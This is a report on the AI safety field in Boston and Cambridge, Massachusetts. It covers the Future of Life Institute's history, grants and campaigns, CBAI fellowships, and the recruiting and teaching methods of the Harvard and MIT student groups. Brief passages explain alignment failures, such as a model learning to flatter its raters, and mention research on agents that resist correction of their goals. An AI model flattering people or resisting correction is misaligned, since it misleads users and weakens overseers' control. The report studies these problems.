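# AI safety in Boston and Cambridge, Massachusetts: why the area trains researchers but employs few

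## AI safety work in Greater Boston: the people, places and terms

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially very capable ones. Greater Boston, which includes Boston, Cambridge and the surrounding towns, has been a centre of this work since 2014, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched in Cambridge. FLI is a nonprofit that funds research and campaigns on risks from powerful technology. Students at Harvard and MIT started their own AI safety groups in 2022. Those groups, a nonprofit that supports them and several university laboratories have introduced hundreds of people to the field. Many of these newcomers later took jobs in California, London or elsewhere because few local organisations offered them lasting work.

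### What the work consists of

People in the field worry about very different kinds of harm. *Our Mission*, a statement by Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST), mentions chemical and biological weapons that criminals or states might design with AI. It also mentions a gradual handover of decisions to machines that leaves people unable to steer events, and an AI system that in training acquires goals at odds with human values and then acts against humanity. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) calls itself a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Many academics use similar methods to study more immediate problems, such as deepfakes or unreliable chatbots, and some of them would not call their work AI safety. Any count of safety researchers in a university town therefore depends on which work is included.

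Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, treats alignment as a propensity, separate from ability. A model may be able to write a computer virus; alignment concerns whether it uses such abilities in ways people want. The definition leaves open whether those people are the developer, the user, a particular community or society at large.

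Goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation are two common terms for ways alignment can fail. In goal misspecification, developers set an objective that only approximates what they want. For example, a model rewarded whenever a human rater likes its answer may learn to flatter the rater. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even with a sound objective, because the system learns a different goal that also fits the training data. A program trained only in mazes with the exit on the right may learn to go right rather than to find the exit, and the error will show only when somebody moves the exit.

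Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, consists of layers of connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, and a large model has billions of them. Programmers don't choose these strengths one by one, so nobody can tell why the model gave one answer and not another just by looking at them. In a typical experiment, researchers record the activity of the units while the model processes many texts and look for a pattern that accompanies some concept. They then strengthen or erase the pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. Researchers have made some progress, but their understanding is still partial. David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, told a journalist that one such result was evidence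 that "the black box is not totally opaque", as quoted in Northeastern's *David Bau in the Press*.

AI governance covers the rules and institutions around AI: laws, technical standards, outside audits, and companies' promises about what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. It draws lawyers and political scientists as well as programmers. AISST teaches it in a separate course, and AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* lists topics including the pace of AI progress, threats from misuse and misalignment, and audits. Governance and technical work overlap. In autumn 2025 the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard centre for the study of the internet and society, began work on controls for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and on tools for examining models' internal reasoning. It also began studying the disputes between people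 who want AI to advance faster, people who stress its dangers, and people who doubt both groups' claims.

### Who does it, and who pays

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ many of the field's researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. These companies pay salaries from investment and sales, and their safety staff can examine models that outsiders can use only through a public interface, if at all.

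Independent nonprofits depend mostly on donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), now in Berkeley, dates from 2000, and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco from 2022. Britain and the United States each set up a government AI safety institute in 2023. Among university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI has been at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2016. A university group usually has one or two professors with permanent posts and a larger number of students and junior researchers on temporary contracts.

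Field-building organisations bring people into a research field instead of doing the research themselves. The main local one is the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI). Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building* records a grant of $387,741 to CBAI for outreach and education, including support for the student groups at Harvard and MIT. CBAI's fundraising page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*, emphasises educational programmes, but its job advertisement, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, describes it as a research nonprofit that produces original work and also runs fellowships.

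Many of the field's early organisers and funders came from two overlapping groups, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. The movement took shape around 2010, partly in Oxford, and many of its members came to rank catastrophe from AI among the most pressing problems. The rationalist community grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the discussion site he started in 2009. He had already founded MIRI by then. Rationalists try to reason more accurately, and they discussed the dangers of advanced AI long before most academics did.

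Both circles settled in the San Francisco Bay Area well before Harvard or MIT had a student group. MIRI moved there in February 2005, according to Ruby's wiki entry *The SF Bay Area*, last updated in 2020. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, moved there from New York in 2013. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, followed in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019. By then members of the community were arguing over whether newcomers should keep moving to the Bay. Supporters pointed to jobs and collaborators, while critics described newcomers who were lonely and competed for the time of a few well-connected people.

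The area's AI safety work is tied to effective altruism through funding and recruitment. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that grew out of GiveWell and was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, supports MAIA. CBAI advertises its programmes on effective altruist websites, and one listing, *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*, includes engagement with the movement among the benefits of taking part.

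### The local map

Almost everything lies within a few miles. Cambridge faces Boston across the Charles River, and the subway's Red Line connects its main squares. The Harvard students and CBAI's fellows meet in offices in Harvard Square, beside the university. Central Square is one stop towards Boston, followed by Kendall Square, which is next to MIT and has a dense cluster of biotechnology and software companies. Northeastern University is across the river in Boston. The short distances let the groups share people. AISST takes occasional students from other universities in the area, and MAIA describes itself as a hub for people from across Boston. The two have also held joint workshops where, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, beginners met researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

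The main local bodies, in rough order of their appearance, are these:

- FLI held its launch in May 2014, an event that CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) announced from the other Cambridge, in England; the Future of Life Institute now has more than 20 full-time staff, spread around the world.
- Harvard undergraduates founded the Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) in spring 2022, by the account of The Harvard Crimson, and the group has since changed its name to the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).
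- MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) began in 2022 too, and now has members in the hundreds.
- CBAI also dates from 2022, and Grantable, a directory of grants, lists it as a charity and as fiscal sponsor of both student groups, which means that it takes in and administers money on their behalf.
- The Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, studies how people and AI systems interact; Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* includes 2025 papers on deepfake abuse and on the risks of models that anyone can download.
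- David Bau leads the Northeastern interpretability laboratory and, as of 2026, directs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project that gives outside researchers access to the internals of large models.
- Harvard students completed research projects on alignment, interpretability and governance in autumn 2025 for a university course, Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025).
- Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would lease an office at One Kendall Square, as Cambridge Day reported.

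These bodies are less independent of one another than they look in a list. CBAI is the parent organisation of both student groups, so they would probably be affected immediately if it lost its funding. MAIA's faculty adviser, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, is a founder and the president of FLI.

### Training places and lasting jobs

Greater Boston's record in training AI safety researchers can be measured by how many people it teaches, mentors and places in work, wherever that work is. Its record as an employer can be measured by how many lasting, salaried safety research posts it has. A Harvard graduate who takes a research job in San Francisco counts only toward the first measure.

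Research output is not a reliable measure of local jobs either. AISST (2024) counted more than 24 technical papers and governance works that its members had released since the start of June that year. Those members had spent the summer in Cambridge, San Francisco, New York, London, Washington and several other cities. A student group can evidently produce a lot of research without the support of a local employer.

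Local organisations use the word "fellowship" for two different things. One is the introductory fellowship, a reading course in small discussion groups that is open to beginners. At AISST it lasts eight weeks, and each group meets once a week for two hours over lunch or dinner. Participants receive no salary and can fit the course around a degree or a job. This report counts it as a student place.

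A research fellowship is a paid, full-time programme of about two months in which a fellow does a project under a mentor. For spring 2026, Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Apply Now CBAI Spring Research Fellowship in AI Safety* offered up to 15 people $8,000 each for ten weeks, with housing and weekday meals. Fellows could apply to extend their research by up to four months, so the longest possible stay was little more than half a year. About half of CBAI's first cohort had received extensions of one to four months.

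Fifteen fellows working for ten weeks do 150 weeks of work, about as much as three researchers employed for a year. Counting each fellow as a year-round researcher in the area therefore overstates the programme's contribution about fivefold, though 15 is the correct count of people trained.

Doctoral and postdoctoral posts are harder to classify as training or employment. A PhD in the United States commonly takes five or six years and a postdoctoral post perhaps two or three, and both are paid. The Bau Lab invites applications from graduate students and postdocs and points engineers to fellowships at NDIF. People in such posts may do safety research in Boston full-time for longer than many employees stay at a company, but the posts are fixed-term, and their holders then have to look for work in Boston or elsewhere. It seems best to report these posts separately, because counting them as jobs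 makes the universities substantial employers, while the remaining jobs are mainly held by professors and a few permanent research staff.

Even a salaried, open-ended job may fall outside the definition. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative advertised for a research program associate, at $100,000 to $125,000 a year, who would match fellows with mentors and design the structures that support their projects. This is a local job in AI safety, but the associate would support researchers rather than do research. Company offices pose a similar problem on a larger scale. Banker & Tradesman's *Anthropic Inks 24K SF Kendall Square Lease* puts the firm's existing Cambridge staff at more than 50, but that figure includes all employees, and a frontier lab needs engineers and salespeople as well as safety researchers.

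## The Future of Life Institute, from volunteer meetings to international campaigns

FLI is the oldest AI safety organisation in Greater Boston, and its founders hoped to build a hub there. Within two years it was giving away millions of dollars, and by 2026 it was running political campaigns in the United States and Europe. Little of that work is visibly connected to Boston.

### A volunteer group at MIT

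FLI had four founders besides Max Tegmark. Viktoriya Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. The contact list in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a Boston University email address for Meia Chita-Tegmark and a University of California, Santa Cruz, address for Anthony Aguirre. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was already giving money to organisations that study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

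The idea came partly from a visit that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark made to MIRI in California while he was promoting his book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Tegmark said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help.

Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, provided seed money, and the group needed little of it. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a digest of the organisation's tax filings, lists income of $201,329 and spending of $22,410 for 2014. Nobody drew a salary. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, according to Future of Life Institute's *About us*. They were local scientists and rationalists who met to brainstorm, with smaller groups for particular projects. Early ideas included improving Wikipedia articles on existential risk and holding meetings where AI researchers would develop safety guidelines.

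FLI launched in an MIT lecture hall on the evening of 24 May 2014. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel on the benefits and risks of future technology. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists George Church and Ting Wu, geneticists at Harvard Medical School, for synthetic biology and personal genetics; Andrew McAfee of MIT for the economic effects of new machines; Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at MIT, for near-term AI and autonomous weapons; and Tallinn for long-term AI. Four of the five speakers worked at Harvard or MIT, and AI was only part of the programme.

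Soon afterwards, Krakovna told potential supporters that the founders wanted a hub on the US East Coast for people who cared about existential risk. Because they were in Boston, they could involve Harvard and MIT researchers directly in their brainstorming and decisions, and the local members of FLI's advisory board came to its meetings. Because FLI had many volunteers and good academic connections, she expected it to do more outreach and less research than the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England. MIRI had just announced that it would concentrate on technical research and leave outreach and strategy to the other three.

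One reader objected that FLI seemed to promote other organisations' conclusions without doing research itself. The reader argued that four closely tied organisations working on existential risk ought to debate those conclusions. Krakovna asked what questions the reader expected them to disagree about. Someone else suggested that FLI take up research directions that MIRI had not chosen. Krakovna replied that a young organisation should avoid narrowing its scope too early. She said FLI was putting outreach first for the moment but was also interested in strategic questions that might complement MIRI's technical work.

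The objection was true of FLI in 2014. It was also a weakness in the plan for a hub, because FLI did no research and so had no research posts to offer, however many Harvard and MIT scientists came to its meetings.

### Puerto Rico and the first grants

FLI held its first big conference, paid for by Tallinn, in Puerto Rico on 2–5 January 2015. The 79 participants included AI developers from universities and companies, economists, lawyers and ethicists. They produced a document on research priorities and an open letter calling for work to keep AI robust and beneficial. More than 8,600 people signed the letter that year, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk cited this support from leading researchers when he pledged $10 million for research.

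FLI then invited proposals. It planned to spend $6 million of Musk's money in the first round on individual projects and new research centres, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Daniel Dewey, who helped FLI run the competition, later took charge of Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI.

In July 2015, the Boston-based Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 grant winners (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). About 300 applicants had asked for a total of $105 million, and roughly one in eight succeeded. FLI gives the size of the round as $7.1 million in its annual report, about $7 million in the announcement, and $6.5 million in *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The 37 recommended amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830.

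Several of the projects addressed problems that alignment researchers still work on:

- Owain Evans, at Oxford, wanted programs to learn what people value by watching what they choose. Existing methods assumed that people always choose the best means to their ends. Evans proposed methods that would allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning.
- Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, asked how a person could control a system that makes too many decisions for anyone to check. He proposed that the system act as its human operator would have acted if involved, which requires it to predict the operator correctly.
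- Thomas Dietterich, at Oregon State University, worked on systems that meet situations their designers never foresaw. Such a system should notice that it is on unfamiliar ground, act cautiously and turn to a human for help.
- Benja Fallenstein, at MIRI, planned simplified mathematical models of an agent that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

The grants partly answered the previous year's objection. FLI still did no research of its own, but it now funded a good deal of it, and the recipients extended well beyond the four organisations the reader had in mind. One recipient, Dietterich, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the main professional bodies in AI.

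Greater Boston received very little of the money. The only grant to an institution in the area was $200,000 to David Parkes of Harvard for a project on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce a good result for the group. MIT received no grants. The table sorts all 37 grants by the lead researcher's institution.

| Location of institution | Grants | Amount | Share of money |
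|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Boston | 1 | $200,000 | 3% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 10 | $1,574,135 | 23% |
| Oxford and Cambridge, England | 6 | $2,058,632 | 31% |
| Elsewhere | 20 | $2,872,063 | 43% |
| Total | 37 | $6,704,830 | 100% |

Most of the English total comes from a single award of $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. The Bay Area's money was spread more evenly, and some of it paid for training. The Center for Applied Rationality received $111,757 to teach reasoning skills to AI researchers, and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford received $88,050 for a summer programme. Greater Boston received no grants for training.

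This is weak evidence about FLI's intentions, because reviewers chose among competing proposals and researchers at Harvard and MIT may have submitted few. A worldwide grant competition is also a poor way to build up one city. Still, 97% of the first large sum FLI had to spend went elsewhere, including to the two regions that already had AI safety organisations.

### The gift of 2021

FLI stayed small for the next five years. It spent between about $470,000 and $3 million a year from 2015 to 2020, and ProPublica records no salaries for any of those years. FLI attributed its low costs in 2015 to an unpaid board and volunteers. One volunteer, Richard Mallah, attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops while working full-time at the company Cambridge Semantics.

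The tax filings may understate the grants. FLI reported spending $2.9 million in 2015, but its filing for that year lists $1.7 million. For the grants, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation managed a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity pays out money on a donor's advice. Payments made directly from that fund would probably not appear in FLI's filing.

Open Philanthropy gave FLI between $100,000 and $250,000 toward general running costs for each year from 2017 to 2020. Its $176,000 for 2020 equals more than a third of all contributions FLI reported that year.

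In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave FLI a large amount of shiba inu tokens, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke. He expected FLI to get between $10 million and $25 million for them, according to *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), a news story reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. FLI raised about $500 million from the tokens.

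The tax filings are roughly consistent with this. FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million for 2021, about 50 times its total for the previous seven years. It also reported losing $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022, presumably because the tokens lost value before it could sell them. If all those losses were on Buterin's gift, about $457 million remained.

Most of this money soon left FLI's own books. Its expenses were $379.0 million in 2022, compared with about $16 million in both 2021 and 2023, and its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million. ProPublica's digest does not give the purpose of the payments, but a transfer to an affiliate seems likelier than a year of such high spending on programmes. FLI had only $5.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024 and did little fundraising in 2025, yet it spent $46.2 million that year. It covered the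 gap from funds that act as an endowment, as Future of Life Institute's *Finances* explains, and these funds include part of Buterin's gift.

Buterin's gift allowed FLI to make grants on a larger scale. In 2021 it started a multi-year, $25 million programme aimed at the most extreme risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Our history*. That is nearly twice what FLI had raised in total before the gift, so the gift almost certainly paid for the programme. FLI also offers fellowships in technical AI safety for doctoral students and postdocs, and other fellowships in US-China AI governance, according to the job board Remote First Jobs. These fellowships pay for research training at a university and do not create permanent posts at FLI.

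Grants to other charities made up $26.7 million, or 58%, of FLI's 2025 budget. FLI spent another $5.8 million on media and outreach and $5.0 million on its own personnel. It refuses donations from large technology companies, governments and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. FLI therefore cannot receive donations from Anthropic itself, even as the company grows in Cambridge.

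### From research to campaigns

FLI had campaigned since its second year, although the MEXC story describes a turn to political advocacy after the gift. In 2015 it worked with Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and others on an open letter against offensive autonomous weapons, which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed by the end of the year. In 2017 it gathered support from 3,700 scientists for a United Nations treaty banning nuclear weapons. It also produced *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small drones that choose and kill their own targets. The same year, its conference at Asilomar, in California, led to a set of AI principles that the state legislature endorsed in 2018.

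FLI's demands on AI companies changed over time. The 2015 letter asked for more safety research, which company leaders could support without giving anything up. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that month FLI published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter started a wide public argument about the pace of AI development, but the leading companies did not pause.

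In October 2025 FLI went further with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be built safely and the public strongly supported building them. In a survey FLI published that month, three-quarters of American adults favoured strong regulation of AI development.

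By 2026 FLI was addressing voters and governments at least as much as scientists. In March it joined other organisations in publishing a set of shared principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Hardin (2026) announced in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*. The organisations behind the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Few of them have any particular connection with AI research. A one-day assembly in Washington later brought together more than 650 leaders and advocates, according to FLI.

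FLI also works with individual governments. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to develop, with FLI's help, training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. In September FLI and six governments were among the sponsors of a forum in New York on a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons. That month Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed calls at the United Nations for countries to coordinate on AI but asked for practical solutions. After the American midterm elections in November, Kleinman (2026, *Statement*) said the "pro-human movement" was winning.

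Some of FLI's current work still depends on technical knowledge. Its AI Safety Index, with a new edition in summer 2026, grades AI companies on their safety practices. The index is closer to research than rallies or petitions are, but it reaches the public mainly as a report card for journalists and officials.

### Staff and offices

FLI's first salaried employees worked largely on policy. The first pay in its tax filings is for 2021, when Jared Brown, its director of US and international policy, received $124,136 and Aguirre received $62,118. By January 2022, Brakel and Uuk made up FLI's European Union team and were recruiting a third member.

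FLI has since grown. Its *About us* page still lists more than 20 staff, but the description of FLI now under Tegmark's account of the launch gives more than 35 full-time staff across the United States and Europe. In July 2026, *Our people* listed 38 people, though some may not be full-time, since one is an adviser on the Middle East and another is a representative in Korea.

Of the 38 people, 20 work on policy, seven in operations and grants, six in communications and four on a programme about desirable futures. Aguirre runs the organisation. Staff titles include UN engagement lead, labour outreach and coalition builder, and liaison to American religious groups. Only a few titles, such as policy researcher and AI safety investigator, suggest that the job is mainly research.

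FLI has offices in California, Washington, London and Brussels, and other employees work remotely, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its *Contact us* page lists the California office in Campbell, near San Jose, and a registered address in Narberth, Pennsylvania. None of these places is in Massachusetts. FLI does not give a location for each employee, so some remote staff may well live in or near Boston, but probably too few to make FLI a major local employer.

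When FLI was still a small team looking for a project coordinator, it already described itself as centred on Boston but geographically distributed. It told applicants that where they lived mattered little, as long as they would travel to occasional events.

Most of the people who ran the Boston meetings did not join FLI's staff either. Krakovna completed her doctorate and moved to London to do safety research at DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. She remains on FLI's board. FLI's annual report for 2015 listed 14 core team members and volunteers. Only Mallah, now FLI's principal AI safety strategist, was still on the staff list in July 2026.

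### How far FLI created a hub

For a time, FLI did what its founders intended. It briefly gave Boston a hub, in the sense of a regular meeting place, and its volunteers went on to organise a conference and a grant programme that would have been impressive even for a much larger institution.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not last as a local institution. The launch at MIT is the only Greater Boston event in FLI's own history of 2014 to 2024. Its later conferences took place in Puerto Rico and California, and its representatives spoke to officials in Brussels, Vienna and Washington. The history would probably leave out small local meetings, so their absence does not prove that they stopped. FLI's lack of a Boston office is stronger evidence that it did not stay local.

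FLI's choice of work explains much of this. Being near Harvard and MIT helped when FLI was mainly trying to persuade scientists that advanced AI deserved attention, but it helped less once FLI wanted laws and treaties, which are made in Washington, Brussels and other capitals. Money made the change easier, since FLI could now pay specialists to work near those governments instead of relying on whoever could come to an evening meeting in Cambridge. The founders were also never all in Boston. Aguirre, who now runs FLI, was working in California when it began.

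Krakovna had put outreach ahead of research from the beginning, and FLI's outreach now extends far beyond Boston, so none of this makes FLI a failure by its own standards. The hub was a separate aim, which FLI only partly met. Its clearest remaining link to the area is its chair, Tegmark, who leads a research group at MIT. When Harvard and MIT students began organising in 2022, FLI was eight years old but had not built a local research employer that could hire them.

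## How the Harvard and MIT student groups recruit and teach

The students who organised at Harvard and MIT in 2022 looked for people who had not yet chosen a career and hoped to turn them into AI safety researchers, whereas FLI had sought the support of established scientists. The students began with about 15 acquaintances. By the end of the year, about 130 people had enrolled in their introductory course, and an organiser at Stanford had borrowed from their plans.

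### Dinner and silent reading

HAIST grew out of a semester of outreach about existential risk. Harvard students handed out *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord about threats to humanity's survival, and ran reading groups and weekly dinners. By spring 2022 they knew who on campus had become interested in AI. In *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, Scott and Wall-Feng name Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack as HAIST's founders.

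The founders emailed interested people individually and followed up with each. Most of these people had read Ord's book or taken either the Arete Fellowship, a seven-week introduction to effective altruism at Harvard, or AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course on alignment that many universities use. Nearly everyone the founders invited joined.

Members had to be considering a career in alignment. The founders applied this requirement loosely and asked for no particular knowledge, so beginners studied with people who had already read a good deal. This caused little trouble, because the beginners learned from the papers and the others learned by explaining them. The founders advised students elsewhere to set a similar requirement, even if it left them with only five members.

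The group met on Mondays from 5:30 to 7:30 p.m. Members ate dinner, read the same material in silence for about half the meeting, and then discussed it. Nobody had to prepare, which made it easier for busy students to attend, and everyone had done the reading before the discussion began. One topic was the interpretability of transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Another was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it has worked out when the people questioning it cannot check the answer. Choosing the readings required knowing the field well, and the founders doubted that the meetings would have worked without a few members who did.

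They also attribute much of the group's success to small things. An organiser wrote to most members before most meetings, asked them to say if they could not come, and made sure the food was good. After three months HAIST had at least 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. This is little evidence of how persuasive the meetings were, because members had to be considering such a career to join.

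Organisers elsewhere also came to favour reading during meetings. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of opinions from organisers of 13 university groups, records nine votes for it and two against. Reading in meetings may not be necessary everywhere, as an organiser at the University of Buenos Aires replied that most participants there read the material beforehand, though almost none did the exercises.

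### Why organisers began with the technical problem

HAIST told students that alignment was an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important. Its website and meetings were mostly about research, with little on existential risk in general. Harvard already had groups for effective altruism, and the founders thought a separate group could attract people with other motives. Research experience would help members get technical jobs. The founders also thought people would enjoy the group more if they worked on a danger as well as talking about it.

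In autumn 2022 the organisers of HAIST and MAIA tried to recruit students who already had the right skills. They advertised on the websites and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics courses, varying the wording for different audiences. They also asked well-connected students to message their friends and people they knew from problem-set groups.

Members heard moral arguments again after they joined. In Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), a profile of AISST member Naomi Bashkansky, Gabriel Wu recalled telling her that he would probably go into academia. She replied that he was one of the few people in the world who could make a difference, and that he had a duty to do so even if another career would be more comfortable. Wu later became AISST's director.

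The technical pitch's contribution is hard to determine. HAIST's first members had mostly come through outreach about existential risk, and one reader of the founders' account asked how the group would have fared without that outreach. The autumn campaign reached many more people, but by then the groups also had an office, free dinners and several organisers working almost full-time.

In the 13-group discussion, later organisers voted nine to a half in favour of mentioning catastrophic risk in advertising. But they voted eight to three and a half against being as truthful as possible in outreach if that meant sounding pessimistic. MAIA now describes itself as a club for people worried about human extinction, which is much blunter than the 2022 pitch.

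### The figures for autumn 2022

The large introductory fellowship started that autumn. Sam Marks, who organised it, adapted AGI Safety Fundamentals, by the OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo's version had seven 90-minute meetings, with reading at home. Marks and his colleagues spread the material over ten two-hour meetings and moved all the reading into them. Because the groups met on different days, organisers could see how the early groups responded to an article and find a clearer one for groups meeting later that week. They sometimes gave groups different articles to see which worked better.

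All but one of the discussion facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. Most were doctoral students, and the organisers had signed most of them up over the summer. Few universities could have copied this. Organisers in the 13-group discussion found graduate students hard to attract, and some thought offering them a role as a leader or mentor worked best. HAIST and MAIA had such roles and enough doctoral students nearby to fill them.

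More than 230 people applied for the course and about 130 enrolled in 13 weekly groups. Towards the end of term, about 60 of them (46%) were still attending. Two governance groups started with 15 people and kept 14. Another programme paired 20 undergraduate and graduate students with research mentors. Two retreats were also held, and 85 people attended at least one.

The number of applicants is probably the most informative of these figures. The groups had found more than 230 interested people before most of the public had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November. They also could not have found that many people in the existing effective altruism club alone, which had between 20 and 50 regular participants in spring 2023, by its president's guess.

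The 46% figure is harder to interpret. Participants received neither pay nor academic credit, and some may have left because they learned that the work did not suit them. The governance groups kept a much larger share of their participants, but the 15 people who chose this small policy course may have been unusually committed from the start.

The figures for the different programmes also can't simply be added up, because the retreats included facilitators, mentors and outside guests as well as participants, so many of the 85 were not new recruits. The research programme began only in late October. One organiser guessed that there were six to ten projects and that almost none of the students had done research before. He thought most of the value lay in what they learned, and he warned applicants that some projects would probably not help with alignment.

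The organisers thought the retreats were unusually effective. At each one, several participants said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment or a related field. Trevor Levin, one of the two people who ran the retreats, had already urged effective altruism groups to hold more of them. According to Scott and Wall-Feng, he advised groups to hold retreats early in the semester, leave plenty of time for conversations in pairs, and mix new recruits with "moderately charismatic people" already committed to the movement. Levin denied that this was manipulation, arguing that retreats helped people act on values they already held. However, people who have just spent a weekend among enthusiasts may overestimate how much they will change their plans.

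No figure from that autumn shows how many people became researchers. Experience at other universities suggests that only a small minority of those who enrolled did. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that fewer than 20% of one group's course participants became engaged members, though more than 90% of its organisers and engaged members had taken the course. At the University of British Columbia, more than 50 people joined a new group's programmes in its first year. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* calls the effect on their careers "significant but not huge", based on little evidence.

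At a rate of 20%, HAIST and MAIA would have gained at most 26 engaged members from their 130 participants. The actual gain seems to have been close to that. The Harvard Crimson counted 35 Harvard and MIT students in HAIST in March 2023, about 20 more than in the original reading group, although some may not have come through the course.

Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that at least 15 members of Georgia Tech's group found AI safety roles in what they call an exceptional year. Placements don't show what these members would have done without the group, but they are a better measure than attendance because they are much closer to the group's purpose.

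Reaching the 2022 figures also took exceptional effort. More than a dozen organisers each worked over ten hours a week, together the equivalent of at least three full-time jobs. They warned that smaller groups would not have this capacity and should get one or two programmes right before expanding.

### Higher dropout at MIT

MAIA lost a much larger share of its participants than HAIST did. The organisers listed poor retention at MIT among their main mistakes but gave no separate figures for the two universities.

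MAIA's most concrete disadvantage was its lack of an office. HAIST held almost all its meetings in its own rooms in Harvard Square. Members also worked and socialised there between sessions, so newcomers met experienced members without anyone having to arrange it. MAIA's meetings moved among MIT classrooms, which made more work for the organisers and probably made the group seem less established.

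MAIA had also started later in the term, and fewer of its participants had joined with friends. The organisers wondered whether MIT students disliked reading groups. MAIA had also concentrated on beginners, and held few advanced meetings for people who were already committed until late in the semester.

These explanations are all plausible, but the problems occurred together in a single term, so nobody can tell which mattered most. The organisers sensibly planned to tackle all of them the following semester, but that meant an improvement would not have identified the cause. MAIA now has an office and still teaches through reading groups, so any local dislike of the format cannot have been overwhelming.

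At both universities, the course covered recent interpretability research only in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left. Many of those who stayed named it as their favourite part, so the organisers decided to introduce technical material sooner. This may have been a good idea, but the evidence for it came from people who had stayed that long, and those who left early might have done so for other reasons.

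### Courses and membership by 2026

HAIST had taken its present name, AISST, by March 2024. It was still seeking official recognition from Harvard at the time, and Bashkansky ran a weekend programme teaching machine learning to members with little technical background.

AISST runs two introductory courses, one technical and one on policy, and people may apply to both. The technical course assumes some knowledge of machine learning. Participants study how companies train language models and why a sound training method might still produce unwanted behaviour. They then study interpretability and current plans for making very capable systems safe. In recent years over a hundred people have applied each semester, and AISST has accepted about half.

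AISST's policy course, the *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, has a similar acceptance rate and draws students of law, business and public policy as well as scientists. Its questions are more openly political than any in the technical course. Participants discuss whether governments should pause AI development, cooperate internationally or support American dominance. They also discuss whether legal liability for harm would make companies more careful, and what American limits on chip exports have achieved.

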